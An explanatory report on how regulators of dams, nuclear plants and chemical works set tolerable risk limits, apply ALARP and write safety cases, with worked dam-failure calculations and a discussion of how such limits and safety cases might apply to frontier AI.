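# From a tolerable level of AI risk to required safeguards and safety cases

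## What a tolerable risk level and a safety case are

Agencies that regulate dams, nuclear power stations and chemical plants often state how much disaster risk they will tolerate and expect operators to show that their sites stay within that level. Some researchers and AI companies want to treat advanced AI similarly. A government might rule, for example, that an AI system may have at most a 1 in 10 million chance a year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people, a figure that *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses only as an illustration. Which safeguards would a particular system then need, and what would show that they suffice?

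The figure in this example is a risk limit, a stated level of risk above which somebody has to act. A safety case is the argument that a system stays below the limit, together with the evidence for it. Both ideas and most of the vocabulary are older than modern AI.

### Risk to one person and risk to society

In this field, risk means a probability and a consequence together. A figure such as 1 in 1,000 has no meaning unless we know what might happen, over what period and to whom. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a paper for the general public from Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of hang-gliding. The chance of dying in a hang-glider is tiny when averaged over the whole country, but that average is useless to someone who flies one.

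Engineers usually calculate risk from failure modes, which are specific chains of events leading from normal operation to harm. For example, a flood fills the reservoir behind a dam, water works through a crack in the embankment, and the embankment washes out and floods the town below. The dam's annual failure probability is the estimated chance that it fails in a given year by any failure mode. To get the expected annual deaths, engineers multiply the yearly probability of each failure mode by the deaths it would cause, then add up the results.

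Individual risk is the yearly chance that one person dies, usually the person most exposed. Societal risk is the chance that a single event kills many people at once. Regulators treat the two separately because the public reacts to them differently. The Bureau of Reclamation, an American federal dam agency, gives an example in its *Governance and Guidelines* (2019) for engineers. More than 100 people may die on American roads in a day and hardly anyone hears of it, while an airliner crash that kills as many is international news.

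A site can meet a limit on individual risk but fail one on societal risk. An invented chemical works, for example, has 6,000 people living around it. Each year there is a 1 in 4,000 chance of an explosion that kills 60 of them, and each resident is equally likely to be killed. One resident's individual risk is 1/4,000 × 60/6,000, or 1 in 400,000 a year. This is well within the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year that HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets for members of the public. But HSE also proposes a societal limit for major industrial sites, under which an accident killing 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year, and the works fails this limit because the explosion's frequency is 1 in 4,000 a year.

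For AI, the societal figure matters far more than the individual one. Hardly anyone would call a system safe if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people somewhere in the world. Yet spread over eight billion people, that is an individual risk of about 1 in 8 million a year, close to HSE's figure for death by lightning (1 in 10 million).

Societal limits are also harder to apply to other hazards. HSE based its limit on the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements. It warned that the limit may not be valid for very different hazards, such as a burst dam, so applying it to AI would need a separate argument.

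### Tolerable risk and the ALARP duty

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes tolerable risks from negligible ones. People live with a tolerable risk for the sake of some benefit, on the understanding that somebody is watching it and will reduce it further where practicable. They ignore a negligible risk, as they mostly ignore the risk of being struck by lightning.

The 2001 document turns this into three bands. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, is unacceptable whatever the benefit, barring exceptional circumstances. Below about 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and the regulator would not usually press for further reductions. The tolerable band lies between these limits. HSE describes the figures as guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most British industries do much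 better and public concern often matters more than the number.

An operator whose risk is under the limit, within the tolerable band, must still make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The phrase comes from British safety law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Lord Justice Asquith interpreted a duty to prevent danger so far as was "reasonably practicable". He said the risk must be weighed against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and the owner escapes the duty only by showing that this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 made the same test central to British safety law generally.

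The numbers came later, after Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE responded with the 1988 document and extended the approach beyond the nuclear industry in 2001. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, much of the dam-safety guidance around the world is based on HSE's framework, though HSE did not write it for dams.

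ALARP differs from an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits because an operator may have to pay for a precaution even when its cost exceeds its benefit. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. Between these extremes, the greater the risk, the further the cost must exceed the benefit before the operator can decline the precaution. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates dams in the United States, prescribes no ratio of cost to benefit, but its *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) describe Australian guidance that does. The ratio is about 10 for dams just under the limit and falls to about 3 for dams near the bottom of the tolerable band. If preventing one statistical death is worth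 $10 million, the owner of the riskier dam should be ready to spend up to roughly $100 million to prevent it, and the owner of the safer one about $30 million.

Inspectors seldom need this arithmetic. HSE explains that they usually compare the operator's precautions with recognised good practice, and weigh risk against sacrifice when a case is complex or a technology is new. Because advanced AI is new, this weighing is hard to avoid, but there is also little experience to base it on.

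### The parts of a safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) gives the standard British definition. In substance, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It has three parts:

- The claim is the conclusion that the operator wants a reviewer to accept, for example that a certain reactor, run within certain temperatures and pressures, stays below the risk limit.
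- The evidence consists of test results, calculations, operating records and the like.
- The argument connects the two, by explaining why this evidence is relevant and why it is enough.

Buhl and colleagues count four parts because they treat the scope, meaning the conditions under which the claim holds, as a separate part. This changes only how the parts are counted. More importantly, a safety case must explain why the system is safe enough, which a stack of test reports or a completed checklist of best practices doesn't do. The operator bears the burden of proof, so a reviewer should treat the system as unsafe until the operator's argument persuades them otherwise.

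*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical factory in 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Until then, operators in these industries typically showed safety by following detailed design rules, which critics thought gave companies little reason to examine the safety of a whole system. Safety cases are now used in nuclear power, petrochemicals, aviation, defence and self-driving cars. In Britain, a nuclear operator needs a licence before construction can start and must produce a safety case that satisfies the regulator's assessors.

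Safety cases are widely used, but their effectiveness is less certain than that suggests. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way, and that some critics think they create false assurance. Better evidence would be difficult to get because the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare.

### The same terms applied to AI

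A safeguard is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm from an AI system. A chatbot's refusal to answer a question is one example, but users see few of the others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, names several kinds: alignment (getting the model itself to behave as intended), sandboxing (running it in a closed-off computing environment), blocking, and monitoring. A company can also limit who gets access. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and most of the debate about risk limits is about these systems.

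An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well a safeguard holds. A developer might ask biologists to check whether a model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, or pay outsiders to try to get around its refusals. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. For instance, the developer may commit not to release the model without additional safeguards if it can guide the novice.

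Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. It is never zero, for a chatbot or for a dam, and it is the risk one would compare with a limit. Some developers and researchers prefer to look at marginal risk, the risk that a system adds compared with a baseline such as existing tools or models already on the market. The two measures can lead to very different conclusions, because a new model may add almost no risk even when the existing risk is already too high.

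Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a chatbot open to anyone with a free account. The claim is that the system's risk stays below their illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million a year. The argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. To support this, the developer lists the abilities a catastrophe would require and argues that the model lacks each of them. The evidence consists of evaluation results, reports from outside testers, the expert advice behind the choice of abilities, and a forecast of how far the model could improve after release. The case allows for a year of expected progress in prompting the model and connecting it to other software. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

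The difficult step in the sketch is getting from evaluation results to a yearly probability of mass death. Evaluations show that a model failed certain tests on certain days. To get a probability from that, someone must also estimate who would misuse the model, how often they would try and what else would have to go right for them. Dam engineers can use records of past floods and dam failures, but there is no comparable record for an AI catastrophe.

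### Where the question stands in late 2026

OpenAI now wants developers to be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run in which a model learns by trial and reward, though its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats full safety cases as something to work towards. This proposal does not seem to rest on an agreed numerical level of risk. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the company has also proposed shared limits on how far a system may exceed human abilities, but it left the exact threshold open, and such limits would not set a level of risk. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared older industries (nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation) and found that government agencies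 commonly define the acceptable level of risk and leave the company to prove that it complies. American nuclear operators, for example, have to show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year. Behrens and Özcan found that AI developers mainly govern themselves, with loosely defined conditions and responses.

There are roughly four views on how to decide whether an AI system is safe enough. Some people would start with a tolerable level of risk and require whatever safeguards bring the estimated risk below it. Others would start with a model's measured capabilities and require safeguards at set capability thresholds, without estimating the probability of harm. Advocates of safety cases would base the decision on a reasoned argument, with numerical estimates as one input. The most sceptical think that nobody can yet make an adequate case, in any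 form, for a system with dangerous capabilities.

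## How dam agencies turn a risk limit into engineering decisions

The Bureau of Reclamation is responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western United States whose failure could kill people or do serious damage. Since the mid-1990s it has estimated how likely its dams are to fail and how many people would die if they did, and has compared the results with a risk limit. Its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) explain the current method.

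Before the 1970s, engineers mostly checked dams against fixed standards, according to *Independent External Peer Review of the Risk Policies and Methodologies* (France, Baecher and colleagues, 2020), a review that Congress ordered. An engineer might calculate, for example, whether an embankment was at least 1.5 times as strong as normal operation required. Engineers considered a dam safe if it met the standard and unsafe if it didn't. A dam whose failure could kill one person typically had to meet the same requirements as one whose failure could kill thousands. For internal erosion, in which seeping water carries soil out of a dam, engineers relied mainly on professional judgment. After several dams failed in the 1970s, federal guidelines encouraged agencies to ask how each dam could fail, how likely each failure was and what its consequences would be.

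### From a story to a probability

A team of engineers starts by describing each failure mode as a sequence of events. One of Reclamation's examples concerns an embankment on fractured granite. Water seeps through the rock at the left end of the dam, where grout does not seal the cracks. When the reservoir reaches a critical height, the water begins to scour soil from the base of the embankment and carry it away through the rock. The soil above is firm enough to support the roof of the growing cavity. More water enters, the upstream and downstream cavities join, and water breaks out at the foot of the dam. The emergency crew cannot stop it. The downstream slope gradually collapses until the crest falls in and the reservoir empties.

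The wording matters because the team will later estimate a probability for each part of the story. The Bureau of Reclamation wants each event tied to a location in the particular dam. It also wants the team to write that erosion starts, not that it could start, because engineers can't usefully estimate the probability that something could happen. The story includes only events that make matters worse. It ends in a breach, but since a 2017 spillway incident at Oroville Dam in California, Reclamation has also looked at serious damage short of a breach.

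The team then divides the story into events, E₁ to Eₙ, and multiplies their probabilities:

P(E₁E₂…Eₙ) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(Eₙ | E₁E₂…Eₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier events have already happened. This can change the probabilities a great deal. A repair crew that would usually reach a leak in an hour may not reach it at all during the flood that caused it, so the team needs the crew's chance of success during such a flood. The first event is usually a load on the dam, such as a flood or an earthquake, with a yearly probability. The product is therefore the annual failure probability for that failure mode.

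In a hypothetical example of the arithmetic, a dam's engineers are considering adding a filter, a layer of sand or gravel that lets water through but holds back soil. The dam has no purpose-built filter, but there is a 50% chance that its outer layers would do the same job.

| Event, given the events above it | Dam as built | With a new filter |
|---|---|---|
| The reservoir reaches a critical height in a given year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
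| Erosion starts inside the dam | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No filter stops the moving soil | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The erosion progresses | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Intervention fails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Annual failure probability | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |
| Expected annual deaths, if a failure kills 100 people | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

As built, the dam has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of failing this way. The filter changes the probability of only one event, but the team multiplies the events' probabilities, so making that event ten times less likely makes the whole failure ten times less likely.

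Flood and earthquake specialists estimate the first probability in advance using published methods. The team usually estimates the others by judgment in a meeting. For each event, it lists the facts that make the event more or less likely, then adjusts its estimate up or down from 0.5 or from the frequency seen in past incidents. A facilitator challenges estimates that do not fit the evidence and can stop the analysis if the team keeps misreading the evidence. Critics doubt that such judgments are reliable, but Reclamation argues that an error of a factor of two or three should seldom change a decision.

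Reclamation estimates deaths mainly from how severe the flood would be in each area and how much warning people would get. Its fatality rates come from about 60 past events over 100 years. None of these involved the sudden flooding of a very large city, so engineers sometimes also use computer simulations. The engineers give a best estimate with a wide range around it and avoid deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

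Most dams can fail in several ways. If there are m failure modes, and mode i has an annual failure probability AFPᵢ and would kill Lᵢ people, then for the dam as a whole:

Expected annual deaths = L₁ × AFP₁ + L₂ × AFP₂ + … + Lₘ × AFPₘ

Engineers usually add up the failure probabilities as well. This slightly overstates the total because it double-counts cases where two failure modes occur together, but the difference rarely matters to the decision.

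The Bureau of Reclamation's *Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) include worked examples adapted from real analyses. One is about an embankment dam about 125 feet high in an area of severe earthquakes. The dam has no engineered filter and stands partly on soft silt and clay.

| What an earthquake does | Annual failure probability | Deaths | Expected annual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The embankment slumps and water flows over it | 0.0006 | 140 | 0.084 |
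| The embankment cracks and erodes from within | 0.0001 | 70 | 0.007 |
| A spillway wall fails | 0.00031 | 55 | 0.017 |
| A spillway pier fails | 0.000066 | 1 | 0.000066 |
| Whole dam | 0.0011 | | 0.11 |

The dam has roughly a 1 in 900 chance of failing each year, and the Bureau of Reclamation gave it the second most urgent of its five priority ratings. Slumping accounts for more than three quarters of the expected deaths, so engineers can also use the table to see where a repair would help most. The deaths column has no total because, as Reclamation points out, a dam cannot fail in an average way.

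### The limit line and the reasons for it

Engineers plot these results on a chart, with the number of deaths along the bottom and the annual failure probability up the side. Each step on either scale is a factor of ten. A limit line crosses the chart in three segments:

- Up to 10 deaths, the line is at a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 a year.
- Between 10 and 1,000 deaths, it follows 0.001 expected deaths a year. The probability at the line therefore falls as the death toll rises, and is 1 in 100,000 for a failure that kills 100 people.
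- Above 1,000 deaths, it stays at 1 in a million a year, however many people would die.

If its failure would kill 100 people, the invented dam's risk is five times the line as built, and the filter reduces it to half the line, or 0.0005 expected deaths a year. Suppose the dam has a second failure mode, a flood over its crest that has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year and would kill 60 people, which adds 0.0006 expected deaths a year. Each failure mode is under the line by itself, but together they come to 0.0011, which is slightly over. Reclamation therefore compares the dam's total risk with the line, as well as plotting each mode.

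The Bureau of Reclamation has explained the figure of 1 in 10,000 in two ways. Its *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation’s Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) relies mostly on history and on the practice of others. When Teton Dam in Idaho failed in 1976, it was the only failure in about 10,300 dam-years of service across Reclamation's dams. That is a rate of about 1 in 10,000 a year, and the agency wanted to do better in future. HSE and dam organisations in Australia and Canada were already using the same figure for the risk to an individual. Reclamation also thought that each further tenfold reduction in the limit would cost dramatically more and that the extra safety would eventually be trivial.

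The 2022 guidelines add an explanation for lay readers. About 2.85 million of the 328 million people in the United States died in 2019, so the average resident's chance of dying in a year, from any cause, is about 0.009. That is 90 times the limit of 1 in 10,000, so living below a dam that just meets the limit adds comparatively little risk. The average overstates the risk for young people, because most people who die are old. But the Bureau of Reclamation had already found in 2011 that 1 in 10,000 was below the yearly risk of death in every age group. A resident's own risk is also usually well below the dam's failure probability, because typically only a few percent of the people in a flooded area die.

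The sloping segment requires a lower chance of failure for dams that could kill more people. In 2011 Reclamation justified this by the public's stronger reaction to accidents that kill many at once. But a constant limit of 0.001 expected deaths gives such accidents no extra weight, since it treats a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100 deaths the same as a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10. The Dutch limit for the chemical industry does give them extra weight, because it requires an accident with ten times the deaths to be a hundred times less likely. Reclamation now regards the exact slope as less important than the principle that dams should be safer if they could cause mass casualties.

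The flat segment at 1 in a million is harder to accept, because the line stops getting stricter where the most people could die. A dam with a 1 in a million chance of killing 10,000 people is still on the line, though its 0.01 expected deaths a year are ten times the figure for smaller disasters. Reclamation keeps the flat segment because reducing an already tiny probability is difficult and expensive, and without the segment these dams would compete for funds with dams that are much more likely to fail and easier to fix. In 2011 the agency also warned that predictions of floods and earthquakes rarer than about 1 in a million a year are extremely uncertain. To compensate for the flat segment, it now expects engineers to look harder for practicable improvements as the potential death toll rises, wherever the dam is on the chart. In 2020, France and colleagues recommended that the American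 agencies review where they cut off their lines.

The AI catastrophes that people worry about most would fall in this part of the chart. The illustrative AI limit from the previous section, 1 in 10 million a year, is ten times stricter than Reclamation's lowest figure. Applying it would require estimating probabilities so low that dam engineers already distrust such estimates.

### The written case for acting or not acting

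Reclamation sees "increasing justification" to reduce or better understand a risk that is above the line, and less justification when the risk is below it. The agency avoids calling the line a criterion or a limit of tolerable risk.

The engineers who wrote the first guidelines in the 1990s warned that the case for action was almost as strong when a risk estimate fell just below the line as when it fell just above. Their successors gradually forgot this warning and, according to the 2011 rationale, came to recommend action for estimates above the line and no action for those below. They set priorities by sorting the estimates in a spreadsheet, even though different people had produced them in different ways. In the 2011 revision, Reclamation therefore began to require a written argument, the dam safety case, for every dam safety decision.

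The case depends on a distinction between uncertainty and confidence. Uncertainty is the range in which an estimate could reasonably lie. Confidence is high when new information is unlikely to change the estimate in a way that matters, above all by moving the dam across the line. Suppose the engineers of the invented dam think the probability of erosion starting is between 0.02 and 0.2. The dam as built then has between 0.002 and 0.02 expected deaths a year from that failure mode alone. All of this wide range is above the line, so confidence is high and further study of the erosion would not change the decision. With the filter in place, the range is 0.0002 to 0.002, which straddles the line. The engineers know as much about the erosion as before, but their confidence is now low and an investigation could be worth paying for.

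The Bureau of Reclamation's *Building the Case* (2019), a chapter of a training manual, recommends this kind of test. Engineers set one probability to each end of its plausible range in turn and check whether the average result crosses the risk limit. If the risk is high, they normally move towards a repair or lower the reservoir when confidence is high, and usually gather more data first when it is low.

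The dam safety case has three parts. The first covers what Reclamation calls deterministic factors, such as the dam's design, construction, condition and the results of conventional engineering calculations. The second covers the estimated probabilities and deaths, and the third covers confidence. The author has to show that the three parts are consistent. If the estimated probability of erosion is high but the dam has leaked very little in 80 years, the author must explain the discrepancy.

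Each step in the argument needs a claim, evidence and reasoning, much as in the safety cases of other industries. A team might claim that the outer zone of an embankment very probably acts as a filter for the core. The evidence would be measurements of grain size in both zones. The reasoning would be that the sizes meet a recognised standard for filters, and that the engineers took enough samples that they are unlikely to have missed a badly built patch.

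A British nuclear operator argues that its plant is safe enough to run, whereas Reclamation's engineers argue for or against taking action on a dam that already holds back water. The agency also tells them to be definitive rather than balanced, because the technical team proposes the decision and managers accept it. This could easily produce one-sided arguments, so the manual calls for an independent group to review the analysis and the case. France and colleagues wanted the agencies to consider the more formal safety cases used in other hazardous industries, which also cover maintenance and monitoring.

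The Bureau of Reclamation calls these risk estimates "little more than index values". They are useful for comparing dams but cannot show on their own that a dam is safe. Some estimates are so high that this limitation hardly matters. In one training example, a dam stands on loose soil 12 kilometres from an active fault, and the soil would lose its strength in a strong earthquake. The expected annual deaths are 0.63 if a failure kills 180 people and about 0.18 if it kills 50. Even the lower figure is about 180 times the limit.

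Another example shows why engineers might investigate a dam whose estimated risk does not justify repair. The builders of this old dam dumped soil and rock from railway trestles and washed the finer material into the middle. They may have left a timber frame buried beside the spillway wall. The ground there has sunk, perhaps repeatedly, and people have seen plumes of moist air on the downstream slope. However, the dam has gone more than 80 years without a significant seepage incident, and no dam of this type is known to have failed by internal erosion through the embankment. The engineers conclude that the risk does not justify a repair, but their confidence is low, and finding adverse conditions in an investigation could justify one.

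A case can also support leaving a dam alone for now even though its estimated risk is above the limit, perhaps because reviewers find an assumption behind the estimate too pessimistic. In one of Reclamation's 2011 examples, the analysts had assumed a 50 percent chance that debris would completely block the spillway in a large flood. Senior reviewers thought this was too high, since smaller floods had washed debris through without blocking the spillway. If an assumption like this were the only reason a dam exceeded the limit, it would make sense to check the assumption before deciding whether to rebuild the spillway.

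After the case is complete, the team uses ALARP in a second pass to look for further improvements that are cheap or easy, even where the risk is low. Reclamation's example of a grossly disproportionate measure is rebuilding an entire spillway to reduce the failure probability from 2 in 10 million a year to 1 in 10 million.

### Why engineers may not design to the number

The Bureau of Reclamation's designers start from the agency's design standards, then use a risk analysis to find where the standard design needs strengthening. Reclamation calls it a misuse of risk analysis to treat the risk limit as the point where a dam is safe enough and aim just below it to save the cost of further protection. Designers may not remove a standard feature merely to save money, even if the estimated risk would stay below the limit. A departure from the standards needs a practical justification and a formal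 waiver.

The invented dam shows what this rule prevents. If a failure would kill only 5 people, the limit would be 1 in 10,000 a year, and the dam, at 1 in 20,000, would meet it without a new filter. Someone designing a similar new dam could use this result to justify leaving out the filter, even if the standards called for one. But the result depends on five estimated probabilities, several of them based on judgment, and the death toll could grow if people build houses in the valley.

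The failure of Teton Dam illustrates a related danger, although Reclamation did not yet calculate risk numbers when it designed the dam. The agency uses the failure to show why engineers should examine the risk of every design change. Tests before construction had shown that the fractured rock under the dam would absorb a great deal of grout. To reduce the amount needed, the designers decided fairly late to dig out much of the broken rock near the surface and fill the resulting trenches with compacted soil. This put easily eroded soil directly against open cracks. The trench walls were also steep enough for the fill to hang partly from them, an effect called arching, which leaves the soil lower down less tightly compressed and easier for water to break through. These trenches were new, but they looked like the cutoff trenches Reclamation had often built, and the danger was not immediately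 obvious to anyone.

Today a team would check whether such a change created a new failure mode and would adjust the design if it did. The team has to do this before comparing the estimated risk with the risk limit, because the estimate covers only the failure modes people have thought of. An estimate for Teton that left out erosion in the trenches would have made the change look like a saving with no loss of safety.

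Numbers have a larger role in repairs. Engineers identify the events that contribute most to the risk and design the repair around them. As a rule of thumb, they try to bring the repaired dam to a tenth of the line or lower, in case more people move downstream or estimates of floods and earthquakes rise. The filter in the invented dam misses this target because it only brings the risk down to half the line. If the engineers also enlarged the outlet so that crews could lower the reservoir in time, the chance that intervention fails might drop from 0.5 to 0.1. The expected deaths from internal erosion would then be 0.0001 a year, a tenth of the line. Reclamation may accept a smaller reduction if cutting the risk by another factor of ten would more than double the cost and the money would do more good at another dam. Aiming for a tenth of the line is also, in a sense, designing to a number,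 but engineers can't use it to justify removing a standard protection.

The risk limit is not much help during construction, when the crest may be ten feet lower than usual for a few months or important instruments may be out of service. Engineers can control these temporary risks in many ways, such as changing the building method or lowering the reservoir. Reclamation therefore does not accept a risk estimate below the limit as evidence that the precautions are sufficient. It uses the estimates to compare plans, for example to find the months when the spillway must stay clear.

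### The Army Corps of Engineers and Australian practice

The US Army Corps of Engineers, another large federal dam owner, uses limits very similar to the Bureau of Reclamation's, and the two agencies wrote the risk-analysis manual together. FERC's *Risk Analysis* (2020) refers readers to this manual for the current state of practice. According to Reclamation, the Corps also treats its limits as guidelines, although it uses HSE's more regulatory-sounding terms, "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk. The Corps considers more kinds of harm in its safety decisions than Reclamation does, including floods when a dam works as intended but has to release more water than the river channel can hold.

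The two agencies also present deaths differently. In an example from the joint manual, one failure mode kills either 34 or 225 people, depending on how events unfold. Reclamation's chart shows it as a single point at 43 deaths, the average weighted by probability. The Corps adds a second chart, which shows the yearly probability of at least a given number of deaths from all failure modes combined. This chart shows that the dam has about a 1 in 70,000 chance each year of killing 225 people, three times what the line would allow for that many deaths. Reclamation finds its own chart easier for managers to understand. France and colleagues warn that managers could confuse the two charts, which look identical but are fundamentally different.

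In 2003 the Australian National Committee on Large Dams set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the person most at risk from an existing dam, and 1 in 100,000 for a new dam or a major enlargement. Its line for existing dams flattens out earlier than Reclamation's, at 1 in 100,000. The committee argued that many old dams cannot be brought fully up to modern standards, so without the flat segment owners would have to abandon those dams.

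Some Australian engineers also apply ALARP differently. They start with the protections a new dam would have and ask whether the owner could reasonably add each one to the old dam. Where a failure would cause great public concern, they give good practice more weight than cost-effectiveness. France and colleagues saw no evidence that the American agencies applied ALARP consistently and in detail, and suggested that those agencies consider the Australian approach.

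## How dam agencies rank repairs across many dams, and what an AI developer could copy

The Bureau of Reclamation cannot study or repair all 360 of its dams and dikes at once. It adopted risk analysis in the mid-1990s partly to get the greatest reduction in public risk for the money it spent. It no longer ranks dams by estimated risk alone, because estimates for different dams are not fully consistent.

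### Five priority ratings

Instead, Reclamation gives each site one of five priority ratings. A main dam and the dikes around the same reservoir usually share a rating.

| Rating | What typically puts a dam there | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| 1, immediate | Direct evidence of a condition that could lead to failure, extremely high risk in normal operation, high confidence | Interim and permanent measures at once |
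| 2, urgent | Very high risk, often from fairly frequent conditions, but no sign of an advanced failure; high confidence | Faster work on a permanent repair, and serious thought about interim measures |
| 3, high | Fairly high risk, often from a rare flood or earthquake; moderate to high confidence | Perhaps interim measures while engineers evaluate repairs |
| 4, moderate | Risk near the limit line from several failure modes, or a high estimate with low confidence | Often only routine monitoring for now |
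| 5, low | Low risk, up-to-date flood and earthquake studies, modern design or recent repairs, high confidence | Routine monitoring |

A dam can get a rating without having every feature in that row. Its rating can change after a repair, or when engineers learn more about the floods it faces, its chance of failing or the number of people below it. For example, a dam in the third group could move up if inspectors found that water was carrying soil out of it. A low risk estimate does not guarantee the lowest rating, since the dam may still have an old design or outdated earthquake studies.

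The team chooses the rating last, after writing the case for or against action. Engineers therefore use it to decide how urgent the work is, not whether the dam needs work.

Confidence in a risk estimate also affects which work comes first. Most recommendations from Reclamation's periodic reviews are to gather more information, for example by drilling into the foundation, testing concrete samples or mapping the area that would flood. These can lead to a larger study of the problem, then a study that compares repairs, and then a final design. When risk and confidence are both high, engineers can move to the later stages sooner. Repairing a dam based on a doubtful estimate could use money that another dam needs, and might not fix the right part.

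New instruments are easier to approve because they do not need a full safety case. They must still provide information about a failure mode the team has already quantified, and their cost must be reasonable. Reclamation says it would probably reject a request for 100 new water-pressure gauges.

### What to do while a dam waits

A permanent repair may be years away, so engineers also consider interim measures, which Reclamation lists roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The cheap ones include informing the public, rehearsing the emergency plan, watching the dam more closely and stockpiling material for emergency repairs. Next come early repairs, temporary structures and changes in how operators release water. The last is keeping the reservoir lower, which can reduce the risk most but sacrifices some of the water or power the dam provides.

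An interim measure can be worthwhile even if it leaves the risk above the limit line or engineers cannot measure the reduction. They consider how often the dangerous condition is likely to occur before the repair is finished, whether the dam is getting worse, and how strong the case for action is. Interim measures may be less urgent when a dam is above the line mainly because a very unlikely failure would kill many people. For example, a dam with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing during a five-year wait.

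Senior managers decide whether to lower a reservoir or pay for major temporary works, unless the dam is deteriorating so fast that someone has to act immediately. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' dam-safety regulation, *ER 1110-2-1156* (2014), releasing water during a flood may mean accepting definite economic damage to avoid a possible failure that would kill people. The Corps puts public safety first and notes that planned releases at least give people time to leave. Under its "do no harm" principle, an interim measure must not increase the risk of trouble at the dam, at neighbouring structures or elsewhere in the river system.

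Reclamation applies a similar idea, called risk neutrality, to changes it makes for other reasons. If it wants to store more water behind an existing dam, for example, the change should not appreciably raise the total risk from that dam or from all of Reclamation's dams together. Engineers might therefore add a filter to offset the extra risk from the higher water level. Reclamation should also be reasonably confident that the starting risk is below the limit line, because keeping an excessive risk constant would not normally be good enough.

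This is a strong presumption, though managers can still weigh a small increase in risk against a project's benefits. Reclamation may even take over a dangerous dam if its owner can't maintain it, because refusing would leave the public worse off. But it generally rejects changes that would significantly increase the risk in ways engineers cannot offset.

### How the Army Corps sorts its dams

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers used to sort its dams into two groups, those it considered safe and those that needed repair, which gave little guidance on which repairs were most urgent. In 2005 it began a quick screening of 671 dams and other structures. According to its *Dam Safety Program* page, it then planned investment in more than 300 dams with moderate to extremely high risks, aiming to deal with the worst first.

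The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers now has five classes, which resemble Reclamation's but are tied more closely to whether a risk is acceptable. Except in unusual circumstances, the Corps considers the danger to life unacceptable in the three most urgent classes. A dam in the fourth class has a risk in the tolerable range but may not meet all the essential engineering guidelines. A dam in the fifth class must meet all those guidelines and have a very low risk. The Corps had to fully evaluate a dam before placing it in the fifth class, so every dam started in one of the other four.

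Dams then wait in separate queues for a study of the problem, a study of possible repairs, and money to carry out an approved repair. A newly discovered danger can move a dam to the front. The most urgent class normally gets faster treatment, but a dam in that class whose failure would threaten few or no lives can end up behind less urgent dams that threaten more. The Corps also tries to split repairs into parts where practical, so that it can fix the worst failure mode at several dams before finishing everything at one of them.

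### What the reviews missed at Oroville

These rankings depend on engineers having found the important failure modes. At Oroville Dam in California, the tallest in the United States, reviewers had looked for failure modes three times in the thirteen years before its spillways failed.

Oroville Dam has a main spillway, a long concrete chute with gates at the top, and an emergency spillway, where water flows over a concrete crest and down a natural hillside. On 7 February 2017, water pushed through cracks and joints in the chute and lifted part of the concrete, and the weak rock underneath washed away. The Independent Forensic Team (2018), outside engineers who investigated the incident, describe what followed as a series of difficult choices. Operators could send more water down the broken chute or let the lake rise until it flowed over the emergency spillway, which had never happened before.

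Managers at the California Department of Water Resources, which owns the dam, tried to compromise by limiting the flow down the chute, partly because they feared that high water in the river would flood the power plant. Investigators later found that the water level beside the plant had been falling when managers cut the flow on 10 February. The managers' own geologists and dam engineers had advised against letting the lake reach the emergency spillway. When it did, the hillside eroded towards the crest so quickly that about 188,000 people had to evacuate. The main dam held, but reconstruction cost more than $1 billion.

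In 2004 and 2009, the review teams found no failure mode of concern at either spillway. The 2014 team essentially identified both of the failures that began in 2017 but ruled them out, partly because the reviews were mainly about accidents that would empty the reservoir. The team asked whether erosion under a broken chute could reach the gates and release the lake, and concluded that it could not. The Independent Forensic Team thought this conclusion might have been correct. But the 2014 team was wrong to drop the failure mode from further consideration, because it could do enormous damage without releasing the lake.

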